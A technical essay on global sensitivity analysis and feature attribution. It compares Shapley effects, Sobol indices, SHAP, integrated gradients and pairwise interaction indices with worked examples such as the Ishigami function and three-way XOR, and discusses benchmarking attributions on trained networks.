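Shapley values came into sensitivity analysis separately from their use in explaining predictions. As *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) recounts, one literature used them to explain specific predictions and another to allocate a model's overall variance among its inputs. The averaging over orders is the same in both, but the quantity that the inputs build up is different. In SHAP it is the prediction at one point. In the Shapley effect it is the variance that a set of inputs explains,

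val(u) = Var( E[ f | x_u ] ) = Σ_{v⊆u} σ_v²

The random-order argument then applies without change. The variance σ_u² enters when the last member of u arrives, so each member receives σ_u²/|u| on average. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, credit this result to Owen's work of 2014. An ordering follows from it immediately. The first-order index counts only the main effect, the Shapley effect adds a fraction of each interaction, and the total index adds the whole of it, so

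S_i ≤ Shapley effect of i ≤ T_i

once we divide the Shapley effect by the output variance. All three are equal if and only if input i has no interactions. The normalised mean square of SHAP fits in between the first two, because 1/|u|² is never larger than 1/|u|.

The ordering provides a quick check on estimates, and the width of the gap indicates how large the interactions are. In *Estimating Shapley Effects in Big-Data Emulation and Regression Settings*, Horiguchi and Pratola (2023) estimated all three indices for the 11 inputs of a climate simulator, using a sum of regression trees fitted to 110 runs. They found that the three estimates were close together for every input and concluded that interactions of any order were small.

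Sharing the interaction between x1 and x3 equally attributes 0.061 to x3 if we halve the interaction and then square each half, but 0.122 if we square the whole interaction and then halve the result. Borgonovo and colleagues discuss a local quantity that makes the second calculation explicit. At each point x, the set S has the value (F_S(x) − F_∅)², and the average of this value over all x is exactly the explained variance val(S). Since Shapley values are linear in the values of the sets, averaging the local attributions gives the Shapley effect. A benchmark's documentation has to specify which calculation it uses, because the two differ by a factor of two for a pure two-input interaction.

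Each input's share is its Shapley effect divided by the variance of the function, excluding any noise in the observed outputs. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) includes a short proof that the unnormalised effects add up to this variance. In their main simulations, Horiguchi and Pratola add noise with a quarter of the function's variance, so dividing by the variance of the noisy outputs would make every share a fifth too small. They also found that several existing estimators tracked the true Shapley effects of a five-input g-function very well without noise, but struggled with noisy outputs even when the sample was much larger. We should therefore compute reference values from the formula itself rather than from noisy training labels.

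### What a fixed baseline changes

Marginal removal requires many evaluations, so people often replace an absent input with a single baseline value, such as zero or the input's mean. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that a mean baseline gives the same result as marginal removal when the inputs are independent and the function is multilinear (linear in each input with the others fixed). Their function above and the previous section's test function, x1 + x2·x3 + x4·x5·x6, are both multilinear. Such functions can't reveal a mismatch between a mean baseline and the input distribution.

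On the Ishigami function, a mean baseline gives a smaller main effect for x1 and a larger interaction between x1 and x3 than marginal removal does. The inputs all have mean zero, so the baseline is (0, 0, 0). Fixing x3 at 0 removes the term 0.1·x3⁴·sin x1, so the main effect of x1 is sin x1, with variance 0.5. Under marginal removal, the main effect is 2.948·sin x1, with variance 4.346, because its coefficient includes the average of 0.1·x3⁴. The zero baseline moves this part into the interaction, which becomes 0.1·x3⁴·sin x1 and has variance 5.271 instead of 3.374.

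| Part of the Ishigami variance | Marginal removal | Baseline 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect of x1 | 4.346 | 0.500 |
| Main effect of x2 | 6.125 | 6.125 |
| Interaction of x1 and x3 | 3.374 | 5.271 |
| Twice the covariance of x1's main effect and the interaction | 0 | 1.948 |
| Total | 13.845 | 13.845 |

With the zero baseline, the component variances add up to the output variance only if we include a covariance, so they are not shares in the Sobol sense. The two columns use the same function and input distribution and differ only in the replacement value.

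With the zero baseline, the covariance of the SHAP value of x3 with the output rises from 0.122 to 0.226 of the output variance, while that of x1 falls from 0.436 to 0.332. The mean square of the occlusion attribution for x3 is 0.381 of the variance, but the true total index is 0.244. For x1, occlusion still gives the correct 0.558, because sin 0 equals the average of sin x1. Testing occlusion on x1 alone would therefore not reveal the error caused by the zero baseline.

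Baseline attributions also need centring, since their mean is generally not zero. Occlusion of x2 with baseline 0 gives 7·sin²x2, whose mean square is 18.4, more than the entire variance of the output. Subtracting the mean of 3.5 first reduces the mean square to the correct value of 6.125.

This function is multilinear in sin x1, sin²x2 and x3⁴, so a baseline at which all three take their average values, such as (0, π/4, 2.10), reproduces marginal removal. Finding such a point requires knowing the formula, though, and many functions have none. When testing a method that requires a fixed baseline, it is better to use the baseline components computed from the formula as the reference. For baseline SHAP on x3, the correct value at each point is 0.05·x3⁴·sin x1, whatever the Sobol indices are.

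### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients also start from a fixed baseline, so all of this applies to them, but they divide interactions differently from baseline SHAP. For the term x1·x3⁴ with baseline 0, baseline SHAP gives each input one half. With integrated gradients, the derivative with respect to x1 is x3⁴, which equals α⁴·x3⁴ at a fraction α of the way along the line from the baseline to the input. The integral of α⁴ from 0 to 1 is 1/5, so x1 receives x1·x3⁴/5. The derivative with respect to x3 is 4·x1·x3³, which also scales by α⁴, so x3 receives the remaining 4/5.

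In general, integrated gradients divides each product of powers among its inputs in proportion to their exponents. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) proves that this rule and a continuity condition uniquely determine the method for a broad class of smooth functions. The simpler method of multiplying the gradient at x by the input value assigns all of x1·x3⁴ to x1 and four times that amount to x3.

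*Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) argues that the unequal split is an improvement. In x1¹⁰⁰·x2 at the point (2, 2), integrated gradients assign 100/101 of the output to x1, which the paper finds "much more equitable" than equal halves. I think this argument is weaker than it looks, because exponents depend on how we record an input. If a dataset contains z = x3⁴ instead of x3, the term x1·x3⁴ becomes x1·z and integrated gradients split it equally, even though the relationship between the inputs and the output has not changed. Sobol indices and Shapley effects do not have this problem. Owen and Prieur show that Shapley effects stay the same under any invertible transformation of single inputs, and the same is true of the component variances.

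A benchmark doesn't require us to decide which method is right. The weights in integrated gradients vary within a single component, so no fixed combination of component variances can serve as their reference. In the Ishigami function, the interaction term is sin x1·x3⁴ rather than x1·x3⁴, so the split depends on the point. The share of x3 is about 80% when x1 is close to zero and 92% when x1 = π/2. When x1 = π, the term is zero, but integrated gradients still assign about +0.05·x3⁴ to x3 and the opposite amount to x1. If x3 = π as well, these attributions are +4.9 and −4.9, while baseline SHAP gives zero to both.

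Expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients, average over baselines drawn from the data, so the attributions no longer depend on one arbitrary baseline. They still depend on the exponents. For x1·x2² with a mean-zero x1, they assign two thirds of this product to x2. Fumagalli and colleagues put the method in the same category as SHAP, partial with marginal removal, but the two methods evidently can give different attributions.

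Integrated gradients equal baseline SHAP when every term is a product of distinct inputs, because all exponents are then 1. If the inputs are also independent and the baseline is their mean, both equal marginal SHAP. Under these conditions, for x1 + x2·x3 + x4·x5·x6 with mean-zero inputs of variance 1, the mean squared attributions should be 1/3 of the output variance for x1, 1/12 each for x2 and x3, and 1/27 each for x4, x5 and x6. For other functions, we can evaluate the integrated-gradients integral directly from the formula and compare the results point by point.

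### What a global summary loses

A variance share is never negative, but a local attribution can be positive or negative. *Regional Explanations* (2026) traces this difference to the value function, because adding inputs to a set never reduces the variance it explains but can move a prediction in either direction. In the Ishigami function, the marginal SHAP value of x3 at x3 = π is +3.9 if x1 = π/2 and −3.9 if x1 = −π/2. The SHAP values of x3 average to zero over all points, so people square them or take absolute values first, but neither summary shows that x1 reverses the effect of x3.

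The mean absolute SHAP value is the more common of the two summaries, and *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) presents a SHAP-based measure of global sensitivity alongside Shapley effects and the total Sobol index. But the mean absolute value corresponds to no Sobol quantity, even in additive functions. For example, take f = x1 + x2, where x1 is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and x2 is zero 90% of the time and otherwise +4 or −4 with equal probability. The mean absolute SHAP values are 1 for x1 and 0.4 for x2, but the variances are 1 and 1.6, so the two summaries rank the inputs in opposite orders. Since the function has no interactions, the disagreement comes only from how the summaries weight rare, large effects.

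When features interact, the mean absolute SHAP value can reflect the interaction for one feature but not for another. For the Ishigami function, it is 1.88 for x1, 2.23 for x2 and 0.66 for x3. The marginal SHAP value of x1 is its main effect, 2.948·sin x1, plus half of its interaction with x3. This half can enlarge or shrink the main effect but never reverses its sign, and the changes cancel on average. The mean absolute value for x1 is therefore exactly what it would be without the interaction. x3 has no main effect, so its 0.66 comes entirely from the same interaction. A benchmark that summarised SHAP this way could make it appear to miss the interaction for x1 and capture it for x3, even though SHAP divides the interaction equally between them.

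The local values still contain much of what the summary discards. With independent inputs, if we average the marginal SHAP values of input i over all points that share the same x_i, every interaction averages to zero and only the main effect f_i remains. The variance of that average is σ_i², the unnormalised first-order index, so we can recover this index from SHAP values alone. Any scatter at a fixed x_i comes from interactions, and its average variance is Σσ_u²/|u|² over the sets u that contain i and at least one other input. For x3 in the Ishigami function, the average is zero everywhere and the scatter accounts for all of the 0.061, while x2 has no scatter. But the size of the scatter, like T_i − S_i, does not show which inputs interact with i. To identify them, we would have to examine how the SHAP values of i vary with each of the other inputs, or use a method that scores pairs of inputs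 directly.

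## Methods that score interactions directly

First-order and total indices measure how much an input interacts, but not with which other inputs, so they cannot distinguish x1·x2 + x3·x4 from x1·x3 + x2·x4 when the inputs are independent standard normals. Both functions also have Shapley effects of 1/4 for every input, a mean dimension of 2, and SHAP values with the same mean square for every input. A method could match all of these numbers without identifying which inputs interact, so we need a reference value for each pair.

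### Two reference values for a pair

A pair's interaction score can be tested against the variance of the pair's own component, σ_ij², or against its superset index, which also counts every larger interaction that contains the pair. These two quantities differ completely for x1·x2·x3 with independent standard normal inputs, as they do for three-way parity. In the product, the pair {1, 2} has a component variance of 0 but a superset index of 1.

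Both values come from the same double difference. Let T be a set of inputs that excludes i and j, and let F_S be the average output with the inputs in S kept, as before. Then

Δ_ij(T) = F_{T∪{i,j}} − F_{T∪i} − F_{T∪j} + F_T

Since F_S is the sum of all components f_u with u ⊆ S, every component that lacks i or j cancels, leaving the sum of those whose inputs are i, j and any members of T. This sum is the pair's component f_ij if T is empty, and the sum of all f_u with u ⊇ {i, j} if T contains all the other inputs. Fumagalli and colleagues call the first the pure interaction and the second the full interaction. They group the H-statistic, an older measure by Friedman and Popescu, with the pure interactions.

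With independent inputs and marginal removal, the mean square of the pure interaction is σ_ij², and the mean square of the full interaction is the superset index times Var f. If software estimates the full interaction by averaging over K random replacements, the expected mean square of the estimate is too large by a factor of 1 + 3/K. For K = 1 this is the factor of 4 in the earlier formula for the superset index.

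### Shapley-based interaction indices

Most methods in use fall between these two extremes. They average the double difference over contexts T and differ in how they weight the contexts.

Four axioms determine the Shapley value for single inputs: linearity, symmetry, a score of zero for inputs without influence, and efficiency (scores add up to the prediction minus F_∅). Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) point out in *Faith-Shap* that many interaction indices satisfy these axioms once we extend them to pairs. There are therefore several methods, each of which adds a requirement or drops one.

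The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens axiomatized in 1999, does not satisfy efficiency. It treats i and j as a single player, adds all players in a random order, and takes the expected double difference at the set of inputs added before the pair. A component f_u that includes both i and j contributes only if the pair is added after the other |u| − 2 members of u. The pair is equally likely to take any of |u| − 1 positions among them, so f_u gets weight 1/(|u| − 1). For x1·x2·x3, the pair {1, 2} therefore gets half of the three-way term.

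*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) proposes an index that restores efficiency. It first fixes a maximum order, the size of the largest set of inputs that gets a score. With a maximum order of two, each single input gets exactly its main effect, and everything else goes to pairs. The method again adds the inputs in a random order, but i and j now arrive separately, and it takes the double difference at the set of inputs that came before both. The component f_u counts toward the pair's score if i and j are the last two members of u to arrive, which has probability 1 divided by the number of pairs in u. In x1·x2·x3, each of the three pairs gets a third.

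k-SII, also known as n-Shapley values, keeps the Shapley interaction index at the maximum order k and adjusts the lower orders so that everything adds up to the prediction. For k = 2, the score of a single input is its SHAP value minus half the sum of its pair scores.

Faith-Shap uses regression to find scores for single inputs and pairs whose sum over any set S is close to F_S, and exactly equal to it for the empty set and the full set. For x1·x2·x3, let a be the fraction of the three-way term that each input gets and b the fraction that each pair gets. Exact agreement on the full set means 3a + 3b must equal 1. The target is zero on every smaller set, and with three inputs the weights given in *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues) are equal for sets of one and two, so the fit minimises a² + (2a + b)². The solution is a = −1/6 and b = 1/2.

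The table gives the weight of a component with t inputs in the score of any pair it contains.

| Score of a pair | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 4 | Any t ≥ 2 | Mean square for x1·x2·x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure interaction | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 if t > 2 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor, maximum order 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 2/(t(t − 1)) | 1/9 |
| Faith-Shap, maximum order 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/10 | 6/(t(t + 1)) | 1/4 |
| Shapley interaction index; k-SII with k = 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/(t − 1) | 1/4 |
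| Full interaction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The correct mean square for each method is the sum of the component variances, each multiplied by the square of the weight the method gives that component. Only the pure and the full interaction match a standard Sobol quantity. The mean squares for the other methods lie between those two, and all the methods agree if no interaction larger than a pair contains both i and j.

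In the six-input test function x1 + x2·x3 + x4·x5·x6, four pairs interact, and each has a superset index of 1/3. The normalised mean square of the Shapley-Taylor score is also 1/3 for the pair {2, 3}, but only 1/27 for each pair within {4, 5, 6}. Someone who treated superset indices as ground truth would conclude that Shapley-Taylor understates three of the four pairs by a factor of nine, even though its scores are exact.

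The choice matters much less for null pairs. The scores in the last four rows of the table have only positive weights, so their mean square is zero exactly when the superset index is zero. All four can therefore separate interacting pairs from null pairs, even though they disagree about the size of the interaction. As with SHAP values, we must square the scores before averaging over points, or they cancel.

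Single-input scores also need their own references. Under Shapley-Taylor with maximum order two, the mean square of an input's score is its main-effect variance, σ_i². With the same maximum order, k-SII and Faith-Shap give each input −1/6 of x1·x2·x3, which would look like a main effect with variance 1/36, although this product has no main effects.

These differences disappear once the maximum order reaches the size of the largest interaction in the function. Shapley-Taylor, k-SII and Faith-Shap then return the components themselves. The Shapley interaction index has no maximum order, so it still gives each pair half of a three-way term.

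### Disagreements about what counts as an interaction

Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the Shapley interaction index inflates interactions. For a product of n binary inputs that are all present, its pair scores add up to n/2, while those of Shapley-Taylor add up to 1. For x1 + x2 + x3 + c·x1·x2·x3, they calculate main effects by subtracting half of each input's pair scores from its Shapley value. They report the result as 1 − c/3, but their formula gives 1 − c/6, so the main effect is negative above c = 6 rather than above c = 3. The objection still holds, because the main effect should be 1 regardless of c.

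Tsai and colleagues object to Shapley-Taylor in turn, because it pushes all higher-order interactions into the top order and leaves the lower orders impoverished.

The methods can give very different scores for the majority function, another example from Dhamdhere and colleagues. The function outputs 1 if at least two of three bits are present. When all three bits are present and removing a bit sets it to 0, each pair component is 1 and the three-way component is −2. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 and each single input 0, so Dhamdhere and colleagues conclude that majority functions are "all about interaction". The Shapley interaction index gives each pair 1 − 1 = 0. k-SII and Faith-Shap also give each pair 0, and they give each single input 1/3, as if the function were additive.

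I don't think either reading is a fact about the majority function. If we replace absent bits with fair random bits instead of zeros, the pair components vanish, the main effects account for 3/4 of the variance, and the three-way component accounts for the rest. So the removal rule changes the result at least as much as the choice of index does. Marginal and conditional removal also differ when inputs are correlated. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) shows that Shapley-Taylor works with either, but that only marginal removal guarantees a score of zero for inputs the function doesn't depend on.

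Exact index values are available for many models. The Python package shapiq computes 20 indices and related game-theoretic quantities exactly for small numbers of inputs, and Muschalik and colleagues publish precomputed values for 2,042 benchmark configurations. These values can be used to test algorithms that approximate the indices, but not the indices themselves. The accuracy of k-SII and Faith-Shap has to be measured separately, on functions with known interactions.

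### Second-order gradients

Integrated Hessians (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2021) applies integrated gradients twice. The method computes the attribution of input i, treats it as a function of x, and attributes that function to each input j. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, write this as a_ij = A_i A_j f, where A_i is the operation that computes the attribution of input i. The a_ij form a symmetric matrix. Row i sums to the ordinary integrated-gradients attribution of input i, and all the entries sum to f(x) minus the baseline output.

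For i ≠ j, a_ij is an integral of the mixed second derivative of f, so it is zero for null pairs, but for interacting pairs part of the interaction ends up on the diagonal. With f = x1·x2 and a baseline of zero, the first pass gives each input half the product, and the second pass splits each half again. All four entries are x1·x2/4, so a_12 and a_21 together contain only half of the interaction.

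With standard normal inputs, the pair score has mean square 1/4, although the component variance is 1. The diagonal entries each have mean square 1/16 although there are no main effects, so reading them as main effects would be a mistake even if they are exact. For x1·x2·x3, each of the nine entries is a ninth of the product, so a pair's two entries sum to 2/9 of it, with mean square 4/81. As with integrated gradients, the split also depends on the exponents, so these fractions do not apply to functions in general.

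Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, show that applying the Shapley value twice produces the same leak, so gradients are not the cause. In x1 + x1·x2², integrated Hessians put 4/9 of the interaction into the diagonal entry for x2, even though x2 has no effect of its own at a baseline of zero. They instead hold input i at its actual value and measure how its attribution changes as the other inputs are added. If the underlying attribution is SHAP, the influence of j on i and of i on j add up to the Shapley-Taylor score of the pair, so the same reference applies. If it is integrated gradients, the sum equals the score from an earlier method, Sum of Powers, which matches Shapley-Taylor on products of distinct inputs.

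Baniecki and colleagues regard the separate directions as an advantage. With integrated gradients, 1/3 of the interaction in x1·x2² goes in one direction and 2/3 in the other. But this asymmetry comes only from the exponents, and a Sobol component has no direction to compare it with.

A more practical problem is that ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, even when inputs interact, as they do in ReLU(x1 + x2). We can replace ReLU with a smooth function, but then we are explaining a different network.

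Butler and colleagues tested second- and third-order attributions on 3x1x2x3 + x4 + x5 + x5x6 + x6x7x8, with eight inputs uniform on [0, 1]. They fitted a Gaussian process (a smooth regression model) to 500 noisy samples and found the expected interactions in plots of the attributions. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because they report no error measure and the interactions are small. The main effects account for about 88% of the function's variance, and the two three-way components together account for only 1.1%. Inputs with mean zero would have made the test much harder.

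### Archipelago

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) argue in *How does this interaction affect me?* that detecting an interaction and attributing a prediction to it are different tasks. In a review that contains both "bad" and "awful", the second word lowers the sentiment score less than it would alone, so the interaction is positive, yet most people would expect the pair to get a negative score. Their framework, Archipelago, therefore has a separate part for each task.

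ArchAttribute scores a set of inputs by moving all of them from the baseline to their actual values and recording the change in output, so the score includes main effects. For the pair {i, j}, the score is f_i + f_j + f_ij, so under marginal removal its mean square should be σ_i² + σ_j² + σ_ij². A nonzero score is therefore correct for a pair with no interaction if either input has a main effect.

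To detect interactions, ArchDetect computes the double difference twice, once with all other inputs at their actual values and once with all of them at the baseline. It then divides each difference by the distances |x_i − b_i| and |x_j − b_j|, squares the results and averages them. Without the scaling, the first difference is the full interaction and the second is the pure interaction. If the function is multilinear and the baseline is the mean of independent inputs, the average unscaled score is therefore exactly halfway between the superset variance and σ_ij². That is 1/2 for each pair in x1·x2·x3. If we instead draw the baseline at random from the input distribution, both squared differences average four times the superset variance, so dividing the score by 4 recovers it.

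ArchDetect's scaling breaks this match. Recording x1 in centimetres rather than metres divides every score that involves x1 by 10,000 but changes no Sobol index. A test of ArchDetect should either remove the scaling or compute the scaled reference from the formula.

Using two contexts rather than all 2^(d−2) makes the method fast, but it can miss interactions that appear only when the other inputs mix actual and baseline values. For example, in x1·x2·x3·(1 − x4) at the point (1, 1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zero, x1 and x2 interact only if x3 is present and x4 is absent. Neither of the two contexts ArchDetect checks meets this condition. Tsang and colleagues explicitly assume that such cases do not occur. They also merge overlapping pairs into larger sets, so x1·x2 + x2·x3 and x1·x2·x3 both yield the set {1, 2, 3}, although only the second has a three-way component.

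### The theorem on three-way XOR

In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (June 2026) analyzed the parity of three fair bits. They assumed a perfect model with outputs 0 and 1 and replaced absent bits with fair random bits. They proved that the only nonzero component is then the three-way one, which is +1/2 if the output is 1 and −1/2 if it is 0.

According to the theorem, Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and high-order k-SII return zero for every pair of these bits. The Shapley interaction index, k-SII with k = 2, and kADD-SHAP, a related regression method, return +1/4 or −1/4. Aghilar and colleagues call the first group faithful and the second projective.

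The weights derived above show that this grouping depends on the maximum order.

| Score of each pair on three-way XOR | Maximum order 2 | Maximum order 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | ±1/6 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | ±1/4 | 0 |
| k-SII | ±1/4 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction index (no maximum order) | ±1/4 | ±1/4 |

Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap thus give the zeros only when the maximum order is at least three. At that order, both methods also return ±1/2 for the triple, so they lose the interaction only if someone discards the three-way score. At order two, they spread the interaction over the pairs, as the "projective" methods do.

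The result also depends on the removal rule. With a fixed baseline of (0, 0, 0), each pair component at the point (1, 1, 1) is −2 and the three-way component is 4. The Shapley interaction index then gives each pair −2 + 4/2 = 0, while the order-three indices give each pair −2, so the zero and nonzero scores are reversed.

Aghilar and colleagues also trained small networks on XOR with one unused input. They divided the total size of their own scores by the size of each method's pair score, and report average ratios of 411 for the Shapley interaction index, 412 for Faith-Shap and 320 for Shapley-Taylor. These ratios are hard to reconcile with the theorem. For a perfect model, their scores add up to 1/2 and the Shapley interaction index has magnitude 1/4, so the ratio should be 2. They may have averaged signed scores over inputs, which would cancel the positive and negative quarters. Pairs that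 include the unused input could also inflate the average ratio, because their scores are close to zero. Either way, I wouldn't read the 411 as a measure of how much of the interaction the index misses.

### Synergy, redundancy and the missing sign

The broader argument of the paper is that one signed number cannot separate three ways in which an input can contribute. Aghilar and colleagues define these through the gain from adding input i to a context C, which is the resulting drop in the model's expected squared error:

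- Uniqueness U is the smallest gain over all contexts.
- Redundancy R is the gain in the empty context minus U.
- Synergy S is the largest gain minus the gain in the empty context.

For XOR, adding a bit gains 1/2 if both other bits are present and nothing otherwise, so (U, R, S) = (0, 0, 1/2). The same definitions have also been applied to attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. In GPT-2, one head had a gain of −0.02 on its own but a synergy of 0.46, so testing heads one at a time would have missed it.

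The argument is convincing against the common reading of a positive pair score as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. In XOR, the two bits are equally synergistic at every point, but the sign of the ±1/4 score only follows the output bit. The wider claim is less secure, because Aghilar and colleagues say that the theorem is not a universal impossibility result, and a complete decomposition represents XOR without difficulty.

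Sobol indices have no sign at all, so we might expect them to fare worse. On XOR they do not. Suppose the model is exact and the inputs are independent, and we average the squared error over all inputs before comparing contexts. The error with context C is then twice the variance of all components that are not inside C. Adding input i therefore gains 2·Σσ_u² over the sets u that contain i and lie inside C ∪ {i}. This gain can only grow as C grows, so

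U = 2σ_i², R = 0, S = 2(T_i − S_i)·Var f

where S_i is the first-order index. For XOR, Var f = 1/4, S_i = 0 and T_i = 1, which gives (0, 0, 1/2) again. The first-order and total indices thus contain the same information as the averaged triple. Redundancy is always zero because independent inputs can't carry the same information about each other.

The lack of a sign does matter for AND and OR. With two fair bits, AND has the interaction (x1 − 1/2)(x2 − 1/2), and OR has the same interaction with a minus sign. The two functions therefore have the same first-order indices (1/3), total indices (2/3) and superset index (1/3). Yet at (1, 1) the bits are synergistic under AND, where both must be 1 for the output to be 1, and redundant under OR, where one is enough. The triple computed at this point distinguishes the two functions, since for each bit it is (1/4, 0, 1/4) under AND and (0, 1/4, 0) under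 OR. Averaging over all inputs removes the distinction here too, giving (1/8, 0, 1/8) for both.

To test whether a method distinguishes synergy from redundancy, we therefore have to compare its scores with signed component values at individual points. The scores and the components must again use the same removal rule. With a baseline of zero, the pair component at (1, 1) is +1 for AND and −1 for OR. With random replacement, it is +1/4 for AND and −1/4 for OR at (1, 1), but both signs flip at (1, 0).

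## The test function and the network trained on it

The reference values so far come from the formulas of test functions, but attribution methods usually explain a network trained on samples of these functions, and the network has its own Sobol indices. *Goal-oriented error estimation for the reduced basis method* (2013) makes the same point about simulations, where Monte Carlo estimation on a substitute model gives the indices of the substitute rather than those of the original.

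### Which function an attribution should match

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish ground truth about the process that generated the data from ground truth about which inputs influence the model's prediction, even if the model relies on a spurious correlation. The second kind is the right standard for an attribution, since an attribution is supposed to describe the model.

A network can differ from the test function it was trained on even when it makes no mistakes. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two images, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both images correctly. When they showed it the objects separately, its accuracy was still 100% for the edge objects but fell to 50% for the central ones, the same as guessing. An attribution of zero for the central object would therefore be correct for this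 network, although the central object distinguishes the classes just as well. This example is extreme because the two objects always occur together, so the network needs only one of them. With independent inputs, ignoring a useful input increases the error.

Even then, an accurate network can have noticeably different indices. Suppose a network reproduces the Ishigami function (with b = 0.1) perfectly, except that its interaction between x1 and x3 is 20% too weak everywhere. It explains 99% of the function's variance (R² = 0.99), but its interaction's variance is only 64% of the correct value, or 0.156 of the function's variance instead of 0.244. Exact occlusion of x3 gives 0.156, so someone who compared this with the formula would wrongly conclude that occlusion misses over a third of the interaction.

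We can avoid this mistake by splitting the discrepancy in two:

attribution result − function's index = (attribution result − network's index) + (network's index − function's index)

The first bracket is the attribution method's error and the second is the network's. The two errors can also cancel. For example, occlusion with two random replacements per point overestimates the mean square by 50%, which turns the network's 0.156 into 0.234. This is close to the function's 0.244, even though the network's own value is 36% too low.

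A benchmark therefore needs to test a method both on the formula and on the fitted network, as Oh's does. Testing on the formula works for methods that need only outputs or gradients, but not for methods such as DeepSHAP, which pass attributions back through a network's layers. For the fitted network, we estimate the reference values from the network itself, using the same Monte Carlo formulas as before.

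Estimating the reference values adds sampling error, which *Certified metamodels for sensitivity indices estimation* (2011) separates from the error of the substitute model. Sampling error is usually easier to reduce, since evaluating a small network a million times takes little compute.

### How far the indices can differ

The network's prediction error limits how far its indices can be from those of the test function. Let f be the test function, g the network and e = g − f the difference between them. The decomposition consists of averages and subtractions, so it is linear, and g_u = f_u + e_u for every set of inputs u. The components of e are orthogonal, so none of them can have a larger variance than e itself. By the triangle inequality for standard deviations,

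| sd(g_u) − sd(f_u) | ≤ sd(e_u) ≤ RMSE

where RMSE is the network's root-mean-square error. In geometric terms, taking a component is an orthogonal projection, and a projection never makes anything longer. Adding up all components that contain a given input or pair is also an orthogonal projection, so the bound covers total and superset indices too.

With R² = 0.99, the network's RMSE is √0.01 = 0.1 standard deviations of f. The interaction of a null pair has a standard deviation of 0 in f, so its standard deviation in the network is at most 0.1, or 1% of the variance. The interaction of x1 and x3 in the Ishigami function has a standard deviation of √0.244 = 0.494, so its standard deviation in the network is between 0.394 and 0.594, or 15.5% to 35.2% of the variance.

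| R² of the network | Largest share for a null pair | Possible share for the pair {1, 3}, true value 0.244 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.031 to 0.656 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.155 to 0.352 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.213 to 0.276 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.234 to 0.254 |

The bound is much tighter for null pairs because only the square of the error contributes to their variance. An error can also strengthen or weaken an existing interaction, changing its variance by roughly twice the product of the interaction's and the error's standard deviations. A network with R² = 0.99 is therefore good enough to test whether a method finds the right pairs, but measuring the interaction to within 0.01 requires an R² of about 0.9999.

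The indices in the table use the variance of f as their denominator. Software normally uses the network's own variance instead, and Panin (2019), in *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels*, proved bounds for that case. With R² = 0.99, no Sobol or total index of the network can differ from the true one by more than 0.1, and if the true index is zero, the network's can be at most 0.01. For the pair {1, 3}, Panin's sharpest inequality gives a range of 0.163 to 0.334. He also showed that some functions attain this inequality, so it can't be improved without further assumptions. It also implies that if a total index of the network exceeds 1 − R², the true index can't be zero.

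These are worst cases, in which nearly all of the error falls on one component. The error usually spreads over many components, but we shouldn't assume that it will, because a network can easily fail to learn weak interactions. In the eight-input g-function with every a_j = 9, interactions make up only about 1% of the variance, so a purely additive model can reach an R² of about 0.99.

The converse of the bound is false, as Panin points out, because two functions can have the same indices and still differ greatly. Reversing the sign of the interaction in the Ishigami function leaves all seven component variances unchanged, but the new function predicts the original with an R² of only 0.03. A benchmark should therefore report the network's prediction error as well as its indices.

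We have to measure this error on the distribution that defines the indices. If that distribution puts up to twice as much probability on some regions as the test data do, a mean squared error of 1% of the variance on the test data could be as much as 2% on that distribution. If the test data omit a region entirely, the error could be any size. For example, a small error for x1 between 0 and π doesn't limit the error between −π and 0, which is half of x1's range in the Ishigami function. The test points should also be new, with noise-free outputs.

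### Networks trained on test functions

Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo (2022), in *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*, trained a small network on the Ishigami function. They drew 60,000 points and used 48,000 for training and 12,000 for testing. The network had two hidden layers, with 300 and 50 neurons, and they trained it for 100 epochs (passes through the training data).

They estimated its mean dimension from the dataset alone, as the sum of the total indices. They replaced an input's value with the value from another randomly chosen row, rather than drawing a new one from the input's distribution.

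With ReLU activations, the average over 20 replicates was 1.241, with a standard deviation of 0.0066. The exact value is 1.244, rounded to 1.24 in the paper. Results were very similar with tanh activations, and again after adding seven random inputs that had no effect on the output.

Hahn and colleagues then treated every neuron as an output and averaged the mean dimension over each layer. In the first hidden layer, the average was 1.008 before the ReLU activation and 1.1891 after it. Before the activation, each neuron is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the exact value is 1 and the extra 0.008 is presumably sampling error. The average rose again at the second activation. ReLU raised it more than tanh did in the first layer, but less in the second.

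They are right that interactions first arise from the activations and not from the fully connected layers between them, but a fully connected layer can remove interactions again. ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(−x1 − x2) both contain interactions, but subtracting the second from the first leaves x1 + x2, which has none. A similar cancellation must happen in the tanh network, because its second layer had a higher average mean dimension than its output. A high mean dimension in a hidden layer is therefore not evidence of interactions in the prediction.

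Networks can also have interactions before training. In untrained networks with random weights and 200 independent normal inputs, the mean dimension was 1.86 with ReLU, well above that of the Ishigami function, and 1.05 with tanh. A mean dimension above 1 therefore does not show that a network has learned any interaction from data.

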